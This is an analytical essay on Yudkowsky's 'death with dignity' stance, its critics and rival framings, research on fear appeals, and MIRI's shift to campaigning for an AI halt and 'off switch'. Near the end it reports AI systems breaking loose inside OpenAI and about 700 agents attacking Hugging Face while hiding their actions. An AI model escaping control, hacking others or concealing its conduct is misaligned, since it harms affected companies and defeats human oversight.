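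These preparations are less narrow than a bet on one scheme, but they still assume something about the miracle. A secret research team is most useful if the helpful surprise is technical. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky predicted in the same series of conversations that governments would not engage competently with AI. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he described being amazed when some politicians apparently listened to him. They had asked his opinion of a proposed national ban on new data centers, and he had answered that superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added limits on exporting the chips. In that case, a habit of explaining the danger plainly was useful, and a secret machine-learning team would have been little help.

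The advice to work on the mainline, or expected course of events, also depends on whose forecast is right, so two people could follow it sincerely and choose opposite projects. One critic, commenting on the transcript posted to LessWrong as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, complained that hardly anyone outside MIRI's core shared its view that alignment is impossible with current kinds of neural network. For that critic, studying how to align such systems is work on the mainline, but Yudkowsky may see it as an escape into a more comfortable world.

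Some assumptions also become more likely to be true when people act on them. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, reminded Yudkowsky that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling, because people who think cooperation is impossible won't try it. Two laboratories might each be willing to hold back if the other did, and their trust in each other could make the arrangement work. Yudkowsky accepted the point and added it to the start of the transcript. He urged developers who would rather not destroy the world to cooperate with whoever was in the lead, even if that only postponed the end by a year. But this exception covers only assumptions about people, since acting as if a training method were safe doesn't make it safe.

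### Working on one necessary step

Researchers often have to work on one part of a problem while others handle the rest, which can resemble the reasoning Yudkowsky rejected. In the scheme with four assumptions, a researcher might double the chance that training methods produce a controllable system, from 20% to 40%. This doubles the scheme's overall chance of success, from 0.16% to 0.32%, however unlikely the other three assumptions are, so she can do the work without believing they will come true. Yudkowsky valued Chris Olah's interpretability research in this way, even though the remedy was missing.

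If she takes the other three assumptions for granted, she will think her work has added 20 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival, 125 times the 0.16 points it has really added. When she compares it with other projects, she might then turn down one that would add a full percentage point by a separate route.

She can therefore reasonably specialize if she chooses her project based on the real chances that the other steps will succeed, and if her work does no harm when they fail. The second condition is easy to overlook. A technique that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more useful and speed up their development, which could be a good trade if laboratories act carefully and a bad one if they don't.

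### The team that is far behind

In 2022 a LessWrong user, with Yudkowsky's post in mind, used American football to make a good argument for taking more risks. In the example, a team is 30 points behind with eight minutes left. Its opponents will probably allow short passes of about ten yards, which might bring two touchdowns and a 16-point loss. The team needs at least four touchdowns to win, so it should throw long passes even if 95% of them fail, because losing by 30 is no worse than losing by 16. The user thought that a world with perhaps ten years left should play the same way. Ladish's phrase "playing to your outs" applies a similar idea from card games.

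Coaches tend to be too cautious when they are far behind, possibly because losing by less makes them look better. People who measure their work by dignity could make the same mistake if they choose low-risk projects that only make humanity's defeat look more respectable.

However, a failed scheme to stop AI could do much more harm than a failed pass does to a football team. It could destroy trust and use up time that other efforts need, and it could hurt people who had no say in it. A coach also knows roughly how often long passes succeed, because teams have thrown thousands of them. Nobody has a comparable record for plans to save the world from superintelligence, so a scheme that seems to have a 5% chance of working may have none.

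A football team also has one coach, while anyone worried about AI can start a scheme. If 20 groups independently consider the same harmful plan, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a helpful one, there is an 88% chance that at least one goes ahead. The football example therefore supports long shots that don't reduce anyone else's chances, which Yudkowsky also accepted, but not dangerous ones that people launch on their own judgment.

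### Honesty and public fear

When his questioner asks whether to run through the streets wailing about doom, Yudkowsky recommends having a breakdown in private or with a trusted friend. If the people who talk about the danger can't control themselves, others will associate the belief with that behavior, and pessimists will be in a weaker position when an opportunity comes.

Yudkowsky was also wary of frightening the public on purpose. A participant in the 2021 chat asked whether fear might help by making all AI projects harder. Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months, or even two years, would achieve if everyone died anyway. He worried that fear might block the one project that could use a breakthrough, or that officials might turn it into a demand for their own government to build the technology first. The participant pointed out that public disapproval had slowed the genetic modification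 of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that it had also ruled out any good uses and driven the research into other countries. He was probably right that nobody can steer public fear precisely. Still, the example is evidence that public opinion can hold back a technology for a long time, and a long delay is very valuable if researchers could use it to solve alignment.

The questioner then suggests doing the opposite and telling everyone that things are fine, so that people stay calm and supporters who believe there is plenty of hope give more money. Yudkowsky answers that if good people told such lies, nobody could rely on their word when a real opportunity came. He admits that plain talk might drive some listeners to do unhelpful things, but says he tried for a while to avoid alarming people and doesn't think it worked.

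One commenter accused Yudkowsky of breaking his own rule, arguing that if he really believed the situation was so desperate, then calling the post an April Fool's joke at the end was a lie. Yudkowsky replied that a lie is meant to deceive, and that claiming to be a teapot is not a lie if everyone knows he isn't one. The commenter asked what everyone was supposed to know in this case, and several readers said they couldn't tell whether he was serious. The criticism has some force, because honesty helps people coordinate only if they can tell what the speaker believes.

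### Breaking moral rules

Yudkowsky used bank robbery to explain why he distrusts people who propose to do wrong for the greater good. When someone suggests robbing a bank and giving the money to the poor, some people immediately think about the chance of getting caught, the cost of insurance and what would happen if others did the same. Others notice only the poor people who would benefit. He thinks the second group should stop trying to calculate consequences and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong, because otherwise they will behave like film villains whose grand plans the audience can see will fail.

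A commenter objected that results are what count, and that people should break a moral rule if doing so would raise humanity's chance of survival by one in 100,000. That increase would save 80,000 lives in expectation, so the proposal is not absurd if the estimate is correct. Another reader replied that most people's estimates of such tiny gains are wrong, and that the plans they expect to help often make survival less likely.

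The reply is persuasive because a small side effect can cancel such a small gain. If humanity's chance of survival is one in 200, the scheme's benefit disappears if it also lowers that chance by one part in 500. A scandal that drove away a few of the pessimists' allies could easily do more harm than that, and nobody can predict the political effects of a crime accurately enough to rule out such harm.

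Deeper pessimism, however, weakens this part of the argument. If the chance of survival is only one in 100,000, a scheme that truly offered another one in 100,000 would leave the odds unchanged even if it destroyed the existing chance. It would still wrong its victims, but it could hardly make survival less likely. This is why people who think they have nothing left to lose are dangerous. A forecast of near-certain failure therefore can't justify restraint without Yudkowsky's further claim that desperate schemes almost never work.

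He made that claim at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Critics sometimes say that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would be bombing AI companies. *You can’t trust violence* (2026) describes the same taunt. Yudkowsky answered that killing puppies doesn't cure a child's cancer, however certain the parent is that the child will die. He argued that attacking one executive or company would not stop the others, and would turn the public and politicians against the people trying to prevent extinction. He thought only a law enforced everywhere could work.

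Yudkowsky also cited statistics suggesting that nonviolent movements succeed more often. A commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent ones don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40% confident that violence backfires. The commenter found no good direct evidence on movements that combine violent and peaceful protest. Another reader argued that the research is biased, because successful violent groups hide or justify what they did and few academics want to publish a paper in favor of violence. The evidence supports Yudkowsky's position, though not as firmly as he implied.

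### Whether the restraint would survive more hope

In 2022, Yudkowsky argued against crimes and lies largely because they would be futile. He conceded that there might be something to argue about if the world were going to be saved. He also called himself only "relatively" safe to be around, because he would not do anything extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world. A reader who becomes more hopeful could take this as permission to do such things.

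Some readers of the 2026 essay had the same worry and asked whether Yudkowsky would support terrorism if it were a practical way to stop AI. According to one commenter, he replied elsewhere that he had not said so, and linked to his October 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. It argues that people evolved a talent for self-deception, so they may sincerely believe they are seizing power or breaking a rule for everyone's benefit when their actions mainly benefit themselves. A person's confidence that breaking a rule is justified this time is therefore poor evidence that it is.

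This reason for restraint applies whether the chance of survival is 1% or 50%, because people can deceive themselves in either case. Trust also remains necessary as the odds improve. A scheme that truly doubled the odds would be worth far more near 50% than near zero, but so would the cooperation it might destroy. If a scandal lowered the chance of survival from 50% to 49.9%, the expected number of deaths would rise by 8 million.

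A more hopeful person cannot use Yudkowsky's quickest answer, that the world will end anyway. They would have to rely on the arguments that their own judgment is unreliable and that being trustworthy is valuable, which are harder to keep in mind during an emergency. Yudkowsky has not faced this test since 2022, because he has stayed just as pessimistic. But he was already arguing against ends-justify-means reasoning in 2008, long before MIRI's leaders lost confidence in their research.

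## Whether “dignity” motivates people, and the rival framings

Yudkowsky proposed dignity partly as a remedy for despair. He argued that people who expect near-certain failure lose motivation or deceive themselves, that a reachable goal prevents both, and that “dying with dignity” is a good name for that goal. One reader, commenting on Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, agreed with most of the diagnosis, was unsure how much the log-odds helped, and rejected the slogan. Most of the 2022 debate was about the slogan, although the first two claims matter more.

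People's reactions to the forecast vary more than the diagnosis suggests. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post, who put the chance of doom at around 90% within 20 years, had become too depressed to take another job as stressful as the last one. Another felt more motivated by the thought of dying soon, and wondered whether to leave a well-paid job to look for ways to prevent the catastrophe. Optimism can also reduce motivation. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an AI safety researcher, quit his job because he saw “no point” in more speculative alignment work when current methods would probably be enough. This fits the logistic curve, which is equally flat near 100% and near zero.

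### “Tantamount to giving up”

The top-voted reply to Yudkowsky's post, by a user called AI_WAIFU, opened with an obscenity and called helping humanity die with dignity tantamount to giving up on an emotional level. AI_WAIFU didn't dispute the forecast, and said the objection would stand whatever the odds or the best course of action. AI_WAIFU argued that a person who made dignity the goal wouldn't fight nearly as hard and, if humanity survived, would have to look back on having aimed so low. AI_WAIFU wanted a “catgirl volcano lair”, a joking name for an extravagantly good future, and planned to think carefully, put on some rousing music and get to work.

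A colleague of Yudkowsky's loved both the post and the reply. He thought each suited different people, but that the defiant attitude could make people lose sight of reality and the resigned one could make them lose motivation. He advised readers to try several attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. This is sensible advice about motivation, but people can't as easily tell whether an attitude is distorting their judgment. Someone who adopts a more hopeful outlook and feels energetic will notice the energy but may not notice that their forecasts have become worse.

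Ladish objected to the slogan for a similar reason. Its association with terminal illness made him picture a patient who is calm but not fighting to survive, and he thought defining dignity in terms of log-odds couldn't overcome that. He also said that a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt the researcher's motivation. This is one secondhand account, and Ladish said he didn't know how large the effect was.

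### Playing to your outs

Ladish's alternative came from a conversation with Eli Rose and Seraphina Nix about Yudkowsky's post. Rose mentioned a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly usually does better to work out which cards could still win the game, called outs, and play as if one of them is coming, even though it may be tempting to limit the damage instead.

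Suppose, in a simplified version of the game, that a player has 40 cards left in her deck, including two Fireballs that each deal five damage, and her opponent has 12 life points. If she keeps her creatures back to defend, she will last for three more draws but can't win, because both Fireballs together deal only ten damage. If she attacks with everything, she will lose her creatures and last for only two more draws, but her opponent will fall to five life points. Either Fireball would then win the game, and she has about a 9.9% chance of drawing at least one. Attacking is therefore her only chance to win, although defending would delay the loss and perhaps make it more respectable.

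Ladish thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the attitude differed. A good player admits that she will probably lose but focuses on winning. Like Yudkowsky, he warned readers not to assume that a particular clever scheme will work. Playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them, for example by searching for new alignment methods, recruiting exceptionally talented people, or finding policies that would slow the race between laboratories.

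He was very confident that “dying with dignity” was counterproductive for him, and somewhat confident that his own phrase would help people like him. He was not very confident that it should replace Yudkowsky's phrase in general.

### What could go wrong with outs

The most serious criticism, from the commenter Joe Collman, was that people trying to save the world, unlike a card player, can't know all their outs (the ways they could still win). They will play to the outs they have thought of, feel as if they are playing to all of them, and may ruin others without noticing.

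The card example shows how much this can lower the chance of success. Suppose the player has forgotten that her deck also contains four copies of a card that would win the game if she still had her creatures. Defending would give her three chances to draw one, and about a 28% chance of success. Her reasoning is otherwise perfect, but because she forgot those cards, she attacks for a 9.9% chance instead.

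Another commenter noted that one of the outs might be that the situation is less bad than it looks, in which case ordinary good play is better than a desperate attack. Ladish replied that he didn't currently know of any outs, but was working on things that one would probably require and hoping somebody would find one. That is a reasonable plan, but it is very close to Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for an unknown miracle, and quite different from a card game, where a player knows which cards could still win.

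Collman also worried that the phrase would encourage reckless people. He expected *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* to influence most readers for the better, but a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to invent than one that solves the problem, so a few readers influenced for the worse could do more harm than many others did good. Ladish answered that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. The example is not very reassuring, because the cult still killed more than a dozen people. Ladish made a stronger point when he complained that a writer who encourages people to stand up to bullies shouldn't have to add that they mustn't murder them.

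In a game, the worst win is better than the best loss, but real plans can do other harm. One commenter compared a drastic action that improves humanity's chance of survival by 2% with one that improves it by 0.02%. If these are percentage points, the gains are about 160 million and 1.6 million expected lives among the 8 billion people alive. If shutting down the world's computers led to five million deaths, it would save more lives than it took, in expectation, in the first case but not in the second. Someone who asks only whether the shutdown is the best "out", or remaining way to win, would go ahead in both cases.

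A card player also doesn't have to coordinate with anyone. One reader imagined 100 people with no shared leadership, each playing to their own outs and often undermining one another. One person's out may be a public campaign against all AI companies, while another's may be for the most careful company to stay ahead and keep the government's trust. Both could be reasonable, but each could make the other less likely to succeed. Yudkowsky's phrase offers no way to coordinate either, but it gives people less reason to stake everything on a personal plan.

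In *Every point of intervention* (2025), the blogger tsvibt took another framing from a speech in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. A character says that whether a plan will succeed is the wrong question, because people aren't limited to one plan and should try to prevent a disaster at every possible point. This framing reduces the danger of betting on one known way to survive, and it doesn't require anyone to be hopeful about any particular effort. But it suits a movement better than an individual, who still has to choose where to work, and it doesn't prevent the various efforts from interfering with each other.

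### In defense of dignity

The best argument for Yudkowsky's use of "dignity" was that people can judge dignity more accurately than they can judge the chance of survival. Someone comparing two plans may find that both seem to offer no chance of avoiding extinction, yet still have a clear view of which is more dignified. The commenter who made this argument in reply to Ladish called it the crux, and agreed that the framing made no sense for anyone who rejected it.

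For example, suppose one laboratory tests its new system for signs of deception and another does not. Nobody can say whether the tests raise the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.11% or to 0.13%, but almost anyone can see that testing is saner. The commenter compared this to tidying up code without knowing where the bugs are. If humanity had outs and knew how to play to them, the commenter would have preferred Ladish's approach.

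The argument works only if dignified choices tend to improve the odds. The commenter recognized this, and said that dignity had to mean acting sanely and caring about the outcome, not avoiding a fuss or trying not to look strange. Many people use the word in the second sense, so they might reject a noisy public campaign that would help and approve of a well-written report that nobody will read. No one has tested whether people who choose by dignity choose better than people who estimate probabilities, and a test would be hard because nobody knows the right answers.

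Another commenter defended the word “dying”, arguing that if humanity is saved at the last moment, the people in important positions will need to be calm. They are more likely to be calm if they faced the prospect of death years earlier. The commenter thought it a bad sign if someone finds the thought of death too demotivating while the danger still seems distant. A third commenter suggested using both framings at different times. That person had needed a period of mourning and acceptance in 2017, but didn't think mourning was a good mood for getting through a day's tasks, and expected many people to work better day to day by thinking about outs.

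### How Yudkowsky and others cope

Yudkowsky described his own way of coping in December 2025, after Raymond Arnold, another LessWrong writer, asked him to. He said repeatedly in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* that he didn't expect it to help others. He uses three methods:

- He thinks of himself as an author, and considers a character who goes mad because the world is ending to be a cliché. He first used this technique at about the age of nine, when he decided not to become a stereotypical clever, bitter child.
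- He reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him. He sympathized with President Truman, who was angry at the physicist Robert Oppenheimer for making the atomic bomb a story about Oppenheimer's own remorse. Yudkowsky had tried to speed up self-improving AI as a teenager, and he reviewed his mistakes without making a show of regret.
- He simply decides to stay sane, and refuses to plan on falling apart.

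He found the last method hardest to explain. He compared it to a trick for getting out of bed: he pictures himself standing up in a few seconds and lets the picture guide his body. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't have to believe anything false. He thinks some people behave badly under stress because they have told themselves that anyone would. He doesn't claim this explains all suffering, and he said that someone whose problem is a neurotransmitter shortage would probably do better with medication.

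His slogan this time was “Sanity is a skill issue”. He meant that people can solve the problem, not that they should feel guilty if they haven't. The essay never mentions log-odds or dignity points. Staying sane is a different problem from staying motivated, so he may not have changed his mind about the 2022 remedy, but its absence from his list of things that keep him going is striking.

Readers' responses mostly support his doubts. Arnold had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about the risk, and found it useful to hear that he could choose not to be. Kaj Sotala said the harder problem was knowing what a sane response would be, especially for people whose sense of purpose depends on the world outlasting them. A researcher anxious about everyone dying said that nothing in Yudkowsky's essay seemed directly helpful. The researcher had once slept badly until a girlfriend suggested not reading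 *The Precipice*, a book about human extinction, before bed. Another anxious person, commenting on *sam s shortform*, finds it motivating to imagine being a character in a science fiction novel who does useful things in a grim situation, though this doesn't remove the anxiety.

Readers want this kind of advice. On LessWrong's list of posts for December 2025, Yudkowsky's essay has 491 points and Parv Mahajan's *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse* has 407.

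*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, from April 2025, centers on the comparison that put Ladish off. Its writer, who had recently become a parent, compares expecting doom to having a terminally ill loved one, except that the writer and everyone else have the illness too. The main advice is to accept painful emotions without accepting the situation that causes them. A person can feel grief and still enjoy a meal, look after a child and try to change the outcome. The writer hopes to be “creating space for miracles” and puts the chance of a good outcome at perhaps 3% or 5%.

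The guide also describes a kind of self-deception that Yudkowsky's diagnosis omits. He mostly worried that people would escape from despair into false hope. The guide's writer feels the opposite temptation, to treat a bad outcome as certain, because certainty can be easier to live with than uncertainty and further bad news hurts less when no hope is left. Depression can also make every forecast gloomier. A slogan about dying may therefore make it easier for people to settle into false certainty, even if it protects them from false hope.

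The guide's writer thinks that when the odds are very poor, people should sacrifice less of their present lives for the work than they would if their efforts made more difference. Yudkowsky had said much the same about himself in 2022. If dignity motivates people like these, it keeps them working at a pace they can sustain for years.

### Research on frightening messages

Psychologists have studied a related question for decades, mostly by trying to frighten people into healthier or safer behavior. According to a leading theory, the extended parallel process model, people who receive a frightening message judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If they are worried enough, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they can do it. They try to reduce the danger if they answer yes to both, and otherwise try to reduce their fear instead. *Threat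 appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who reduce their fear by persuading themselves that they can text safely.

This closely matches the first part of Yudkowsky's diagnosis, and the practical advice that follows from it has reasonable support. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three meta-analyses in favor of telling people how they can deal with a threat. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes a review in which Ruiter and colleagues examined sixty years of research. They concluded that messages changed health behavior more when designed to build people's confidence in the solution and in themselves than when designed to frighten.

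Whether the research supports Yudkowsky's remedy is less clear. A pessimistic alignment researcher may be able to do the recommended work but doesn't believe it will prevent extinction. Pursuing dignity changes the researcher's goal but not that belief. In the health studies, people are supposed to gain confidence that an action, such as quitting smoking, will protect them. A closer test would be to tell smokers that they will almost certainly die of cancer even if they quit, and see whether they quit for the sake of putting up a good fight.

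### The climate experiment

An experiment on climate change comes closer, because one person's effort barely affects that problem either. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, analyzed data from 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of 11 short interventions or to a control group that read a literary passage. One intervention was a “doom and gloom” message about the consequences of climate change, meant to produce negative emotions.

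The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share information on social media. Finally, participants could do up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for a charity to plant one real tree.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share information by 12.1% over the control group, more than any other intervention. But it also appeared to reduce the number of trees people earned, which suggests they were less willing to work on the problem. It seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate.

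That would worry anyone who hopes pessimism will motivate people, but the tree-planting result has other possible explanations. None of the 11 interventions beat the control group on that task, and several besides the gloomy one seemed to do worse. These included two that weren't especially hopeless, an appeal to work together and an exercise in writing a letter to a child of the future. The interventions that reduced planting all took longer, so participants may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five other interventions, not including the gloomy message, seemed to increase planting. The researchers suggested, as one possibility among several, that vivid descriptions of climate damage might make planting a few trees feel futile.

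Half of all participants also completed all eight pages, which shows that many people will do dull work for a tiny contribution to a huge problem. The message was frightening, but participants weren't told that failure was nearly certain, so the experiment can't show what people do when they believe their side will lose.

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), a later set of experiments, was more encouraging about action in general. It found some effective ways to motivate people, but telling them the size of their carbon footprint was not one of them. Dignity points are also a personal score on a shared problem, so this is a small reason to doubt that they will motivate many people. The comparison is loose, because a footprint measures how much harm a person does and dignity points measure how much they help.

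### Whether this applies to specialists

Most of this research is about members of the public who spent a few minutes on a message. Alignment researchers have spent years thinking about the danger, and they have salaries, colleagues and reputations that keep them working on days when they feel hopeless. People whom the forecast paralyzed may also never have entered the field, or may have left it. The average effect of a gloomy message in 63 countries is therefore weak evidence of how a committed specialist will respond to Yudkowsky's slogan. The research is more relevant to students deciding whether to join the field and to officials hearing about the risk for the first time.

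Committed climate activists may be a better comparison. One of them, a member of the group Scientist Rebellion, wrote under Yudkowsky's post that despair had become one of the main threats to the movement because some members were too depressed to act. The activists responded with training, events and teams to address it. They asked members which useful activities gave them energy, which wore them out, and what would have to change for them to keep working for another decade. The activist said this was working, and that people didn't need optimism to find hope that leads to action. This account comes from one enthusiastic member and includes no figures, but it concerns people who already believed the worst and had to keep working. Changing how they worked seems to have helped them more than a new name for the goal.

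Researchers could test the slogan more directly by randomly assigning people entering the field to read about dignity, about outs, or about neither. A year later, they could record how many were still working on the problem and how accurate their forecasts had been. Accuracy would matter as much as persistence, because Yudkowsky wanted people to keep going without deceiving themselves. For now, the evidence about specialists consists mainly of conflicting self-reports.

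## What the stance has led pessimists to do

Yudkowsky's 2022 post set rules for how to behave but named few projects. One reader complained that he had dismissed nearly everyone's approach to alignment without telling people what to do instead, and that some felt abandoned. Bensinger answered with a list of recommendations.

Bensinger wanted people who worried about AI to reason more clearly and speak more openly with each other. He also wanted the wider field of machine learning to understand the danger, and researchers to find out why they disagreed so much about it. In technical work, he favored new approaches to alignment, especially ways of understanding what AI systems compute. Someone who couldn't do this work might recruit physicists who could.

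Bensinger's other suggestions were ways to prepare for a miracle. He wanted people to consider which helpful surprises were relatively plausible, what evidence would quickly reveal them, and how to respond. This is more specific than Yudkowsky's advice to prepare without guessing. Bensinger also wanted teams that could exploit a surprise, and suggested developing Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, into a world-class group for machine-learning experiments.

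He attached no probabilities to these projects, and none of them involved governments. He still thought alignment was the main obstacle to a good future and the most likely source of good news. Less than two years later, MIRI announced that it was making politics its top priority.

### From research to politics

MIRI had lost confidence in its own research before the "death with dignity" post appeared. In 2017 it had begun a push into new, engineering-heavy approaches to alignment. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI recalled this verdict in its 2024 strategy update and described 2021 and 2022, the period the post comes from, as a search for better plans. During that search, its researchers continued some of the old work on a smaller scale, debated others in the field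 and wrote up their views.

Campaigning looked hardly more promising at the time. Yudkowsky thought that if the most careful companies stopped, another would cause the disaster a little later. In 2022 a LessWrong commenter pointed out that pessimists had already made their case in a book, a magazine and popular podcasts. The commenter doubted that this publicity had helped safety more than it had sped up AI, and thought a campaign against autonomous weapons had probably alienated the military, which would be a serious problem if the military ran the first project to come close to human-level AI.

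OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed public discussion of AI. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down the largest computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and keep lowering the amount of computation anyone could use for training. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy an illegal data center by airstrike, and should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

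He said friends had been telling him that people outside the industry, on first hearing about the risk, often replied that maybe nobody should build such a system, then. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope". He gave no figure for the chance of a ban, but wrote that if governments adopted one, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened. In 2021 he had used "miracle" to mean an unknown surprise that people could only hope and prepare for, but now he was applying it to a particular political decision not to build superintelligence.

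The more likely extinction seems, the more danger such a policy can justify. Suppose a treaty would double humanity's odds of survival, but enforcing it might start a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. Counting only people alive today, the treaty is worth having if the added risk of war is smaller than the chance of extinction without the treaty. Someone who puts extinction at 99.5% could therefore accept an almost certain war, while someone who puts it at 20% could accept a risk of up to 20%. One reader of the article, who put the chance of extinction below 20%, called the plan insane. Another replied that a response of roughly this size could be right even at 10% or 20%. The second reader is correct if a treaty would double the odds, but the first has a good case if it would achieve much less.

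MIRI changed its strategy later in 2023. Its first priority became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its second was to explain the danger to a broad audience, largely to help bring about that agreement, and its third was research. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer thought humanity should attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They preferred to find ways to make people smarter first and let those people work on the problem.

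MIRI gave two reasons for the change. It had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's latest models were more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about persuasion, because the public and policymakers had been more receptive to the argument than it had predicted. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their p(doom).

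Bourgon explained the decision by comparing probabilities, though he gave no numbers. He wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. A person who wants humanity to survive should choose between long shots this way, and doesn't need a special unit of dignity to do so. Bourgon also thought the situation looked a little less bleak than it had a year earlier.

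In a footnote to the update, MIRI researcher Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI could help with policy in the short term but was better at research. In her view, government advisers and company decision-makers needed evidence and workable safety standards more than philosophical arguments. She expected more from influencing them than from substantial regulation within one to three years. Those three years are nearly over, and no international halt is in force. Her prediction about regulation has held up so far, but this doesn't show that more research at MIRI would have achieved more.

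Other people concerned about AI made a similar move. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about AI risk, recalls that until about 2023 the conventional wisdom was that a global pause was unlikely and that it was better to prepare for a race between companies. He thinks people were right to put more effort into a pause after that, but now worries that some have gone too far and treat any preparation for a continuing race as disreputable.

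### The campaign for a halt

In 2024 MIRI summed up its aim as "Shut it Down". Many organizations were already seeking compromises with politicians, and some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. MIRI decided to be blunt because it thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. It accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings.

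This continued the approach of 2022. One of Bensinger's guesses about why Yudkowsky had written the post was that Yudkowsky and Soares had come to think survival was more likely if people spoke more candidly. At that time they mainly wanted candor among people who worked on AI risk. By 2024, MIRI was applying the same idea to voters and legislators.

MIRI also asked for an "off switch", a less drastic measure than an immediate halt. *The Problem* (Bensinger and Howe, 2025) explains that governments would identify the companies involved, track the specialized hardware, and confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. They would also agree in advance on who could order a shutdown and how to carry it out. The same arrangements would help with smaller accidents, so governments that reject a full ban might still support them.

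The off switch is the clearest example of preparing for an unknown surprise. MIRI can't make politicians want a halt, and it doesn't know what might change their minds. But if a frightening accident changed them, a government that already knew where the chips were could act much faster than one starting from nothing. Yudkowsky's secret research team was also preparing for a surprise, in its case a technical breakthrough.

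Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argued that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth, and they hoped to rally enough ordinary people and decision-makers to stop it from being built. MIRI (2025) reports that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that reviewers tended either to love it or to dismiss it. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. Preparing and promoting it cost far more than it earned.

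That winter MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. It counted most of its work on international agreements as research, and only a small amount of technical alignment work remained. MIRI did not estimate in its appeal how much its work raised the chance of survival.

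A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for that kind of evidence, including which past projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that MIRI tries unusual things that each have a small chance of working, and doesn't want to justify every one exhaustively. The employee considered the book a clear success. A research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, but the employee still thought it had been the right bet.

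Yudkowsky had defended MIRI's failed research in much the same way in 2022. A long shot can be a good decision even if it fails, but bad long shots usually fail too, so donors can't tell the two apart from the results. The employee said that MIRI's staff seem to be about right when they estimate a project's chance of working. Outsiders could check this if the staff published their estimates. MIRI did plan to hire someone to measure which of its arguments and publications were effective.

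MIRI kept to the same course in 2026. In June, its *Announcing* (2026) presented a sample treaty meant to show that a global halt is possible. MIRI had compared several ways governments might handle AI, and thought only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

On 16 September 2026, the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares and their colleague Sabien gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), they told readers that they needed "all hands on deck". They recounted that AI systems had broken loose inside OpenAI in May and begun hacking other companies in July. OpenAI didn't disclose this until the end of July, and investigators reported in August that it was much worse than the first announcements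 had implied.

*Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that many of them tried to hide what they did. Soares said this gave him hope, because it demonstrated parts of his argument in public without causing any known lasting harm. The attack was bad news about how well companies control their systems, but it may have made a halt more likely. MIRI had anticipated something like this in 2024, when it wrote that early policy work might become useful after a serious but survivable AI disaster.

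### Whether the halt replaces the forecast

Yudkowsky opened the 2022 post by predicting that humanity would not solve alignment, try very hard, or put up much of a fight. The campaign for a halt tries to make the last two predictions false. It does not try to change the first, because MIRI still thinks researchers are nowhere near a solution, and a halt would let humanity survive without one for as long as the halt lasted.

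MIRI's recent statements can sound much more hopeful than the post. In the heading of their essay's last part, Bensinger and Howe claimed that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in their book that the default outcome is lethal but that "the situation is not hopeless". Both statements are compatible with a low chance of survival, because they are about what would happen if governments acted, and governments may not.

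Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 1% chance of an effective halt, that humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving if it happened, and that its chance is otherwise 0.1%. The overall chance of survival is the sum of the two routes:

p = (0.01 × 0.5) + (0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.6%

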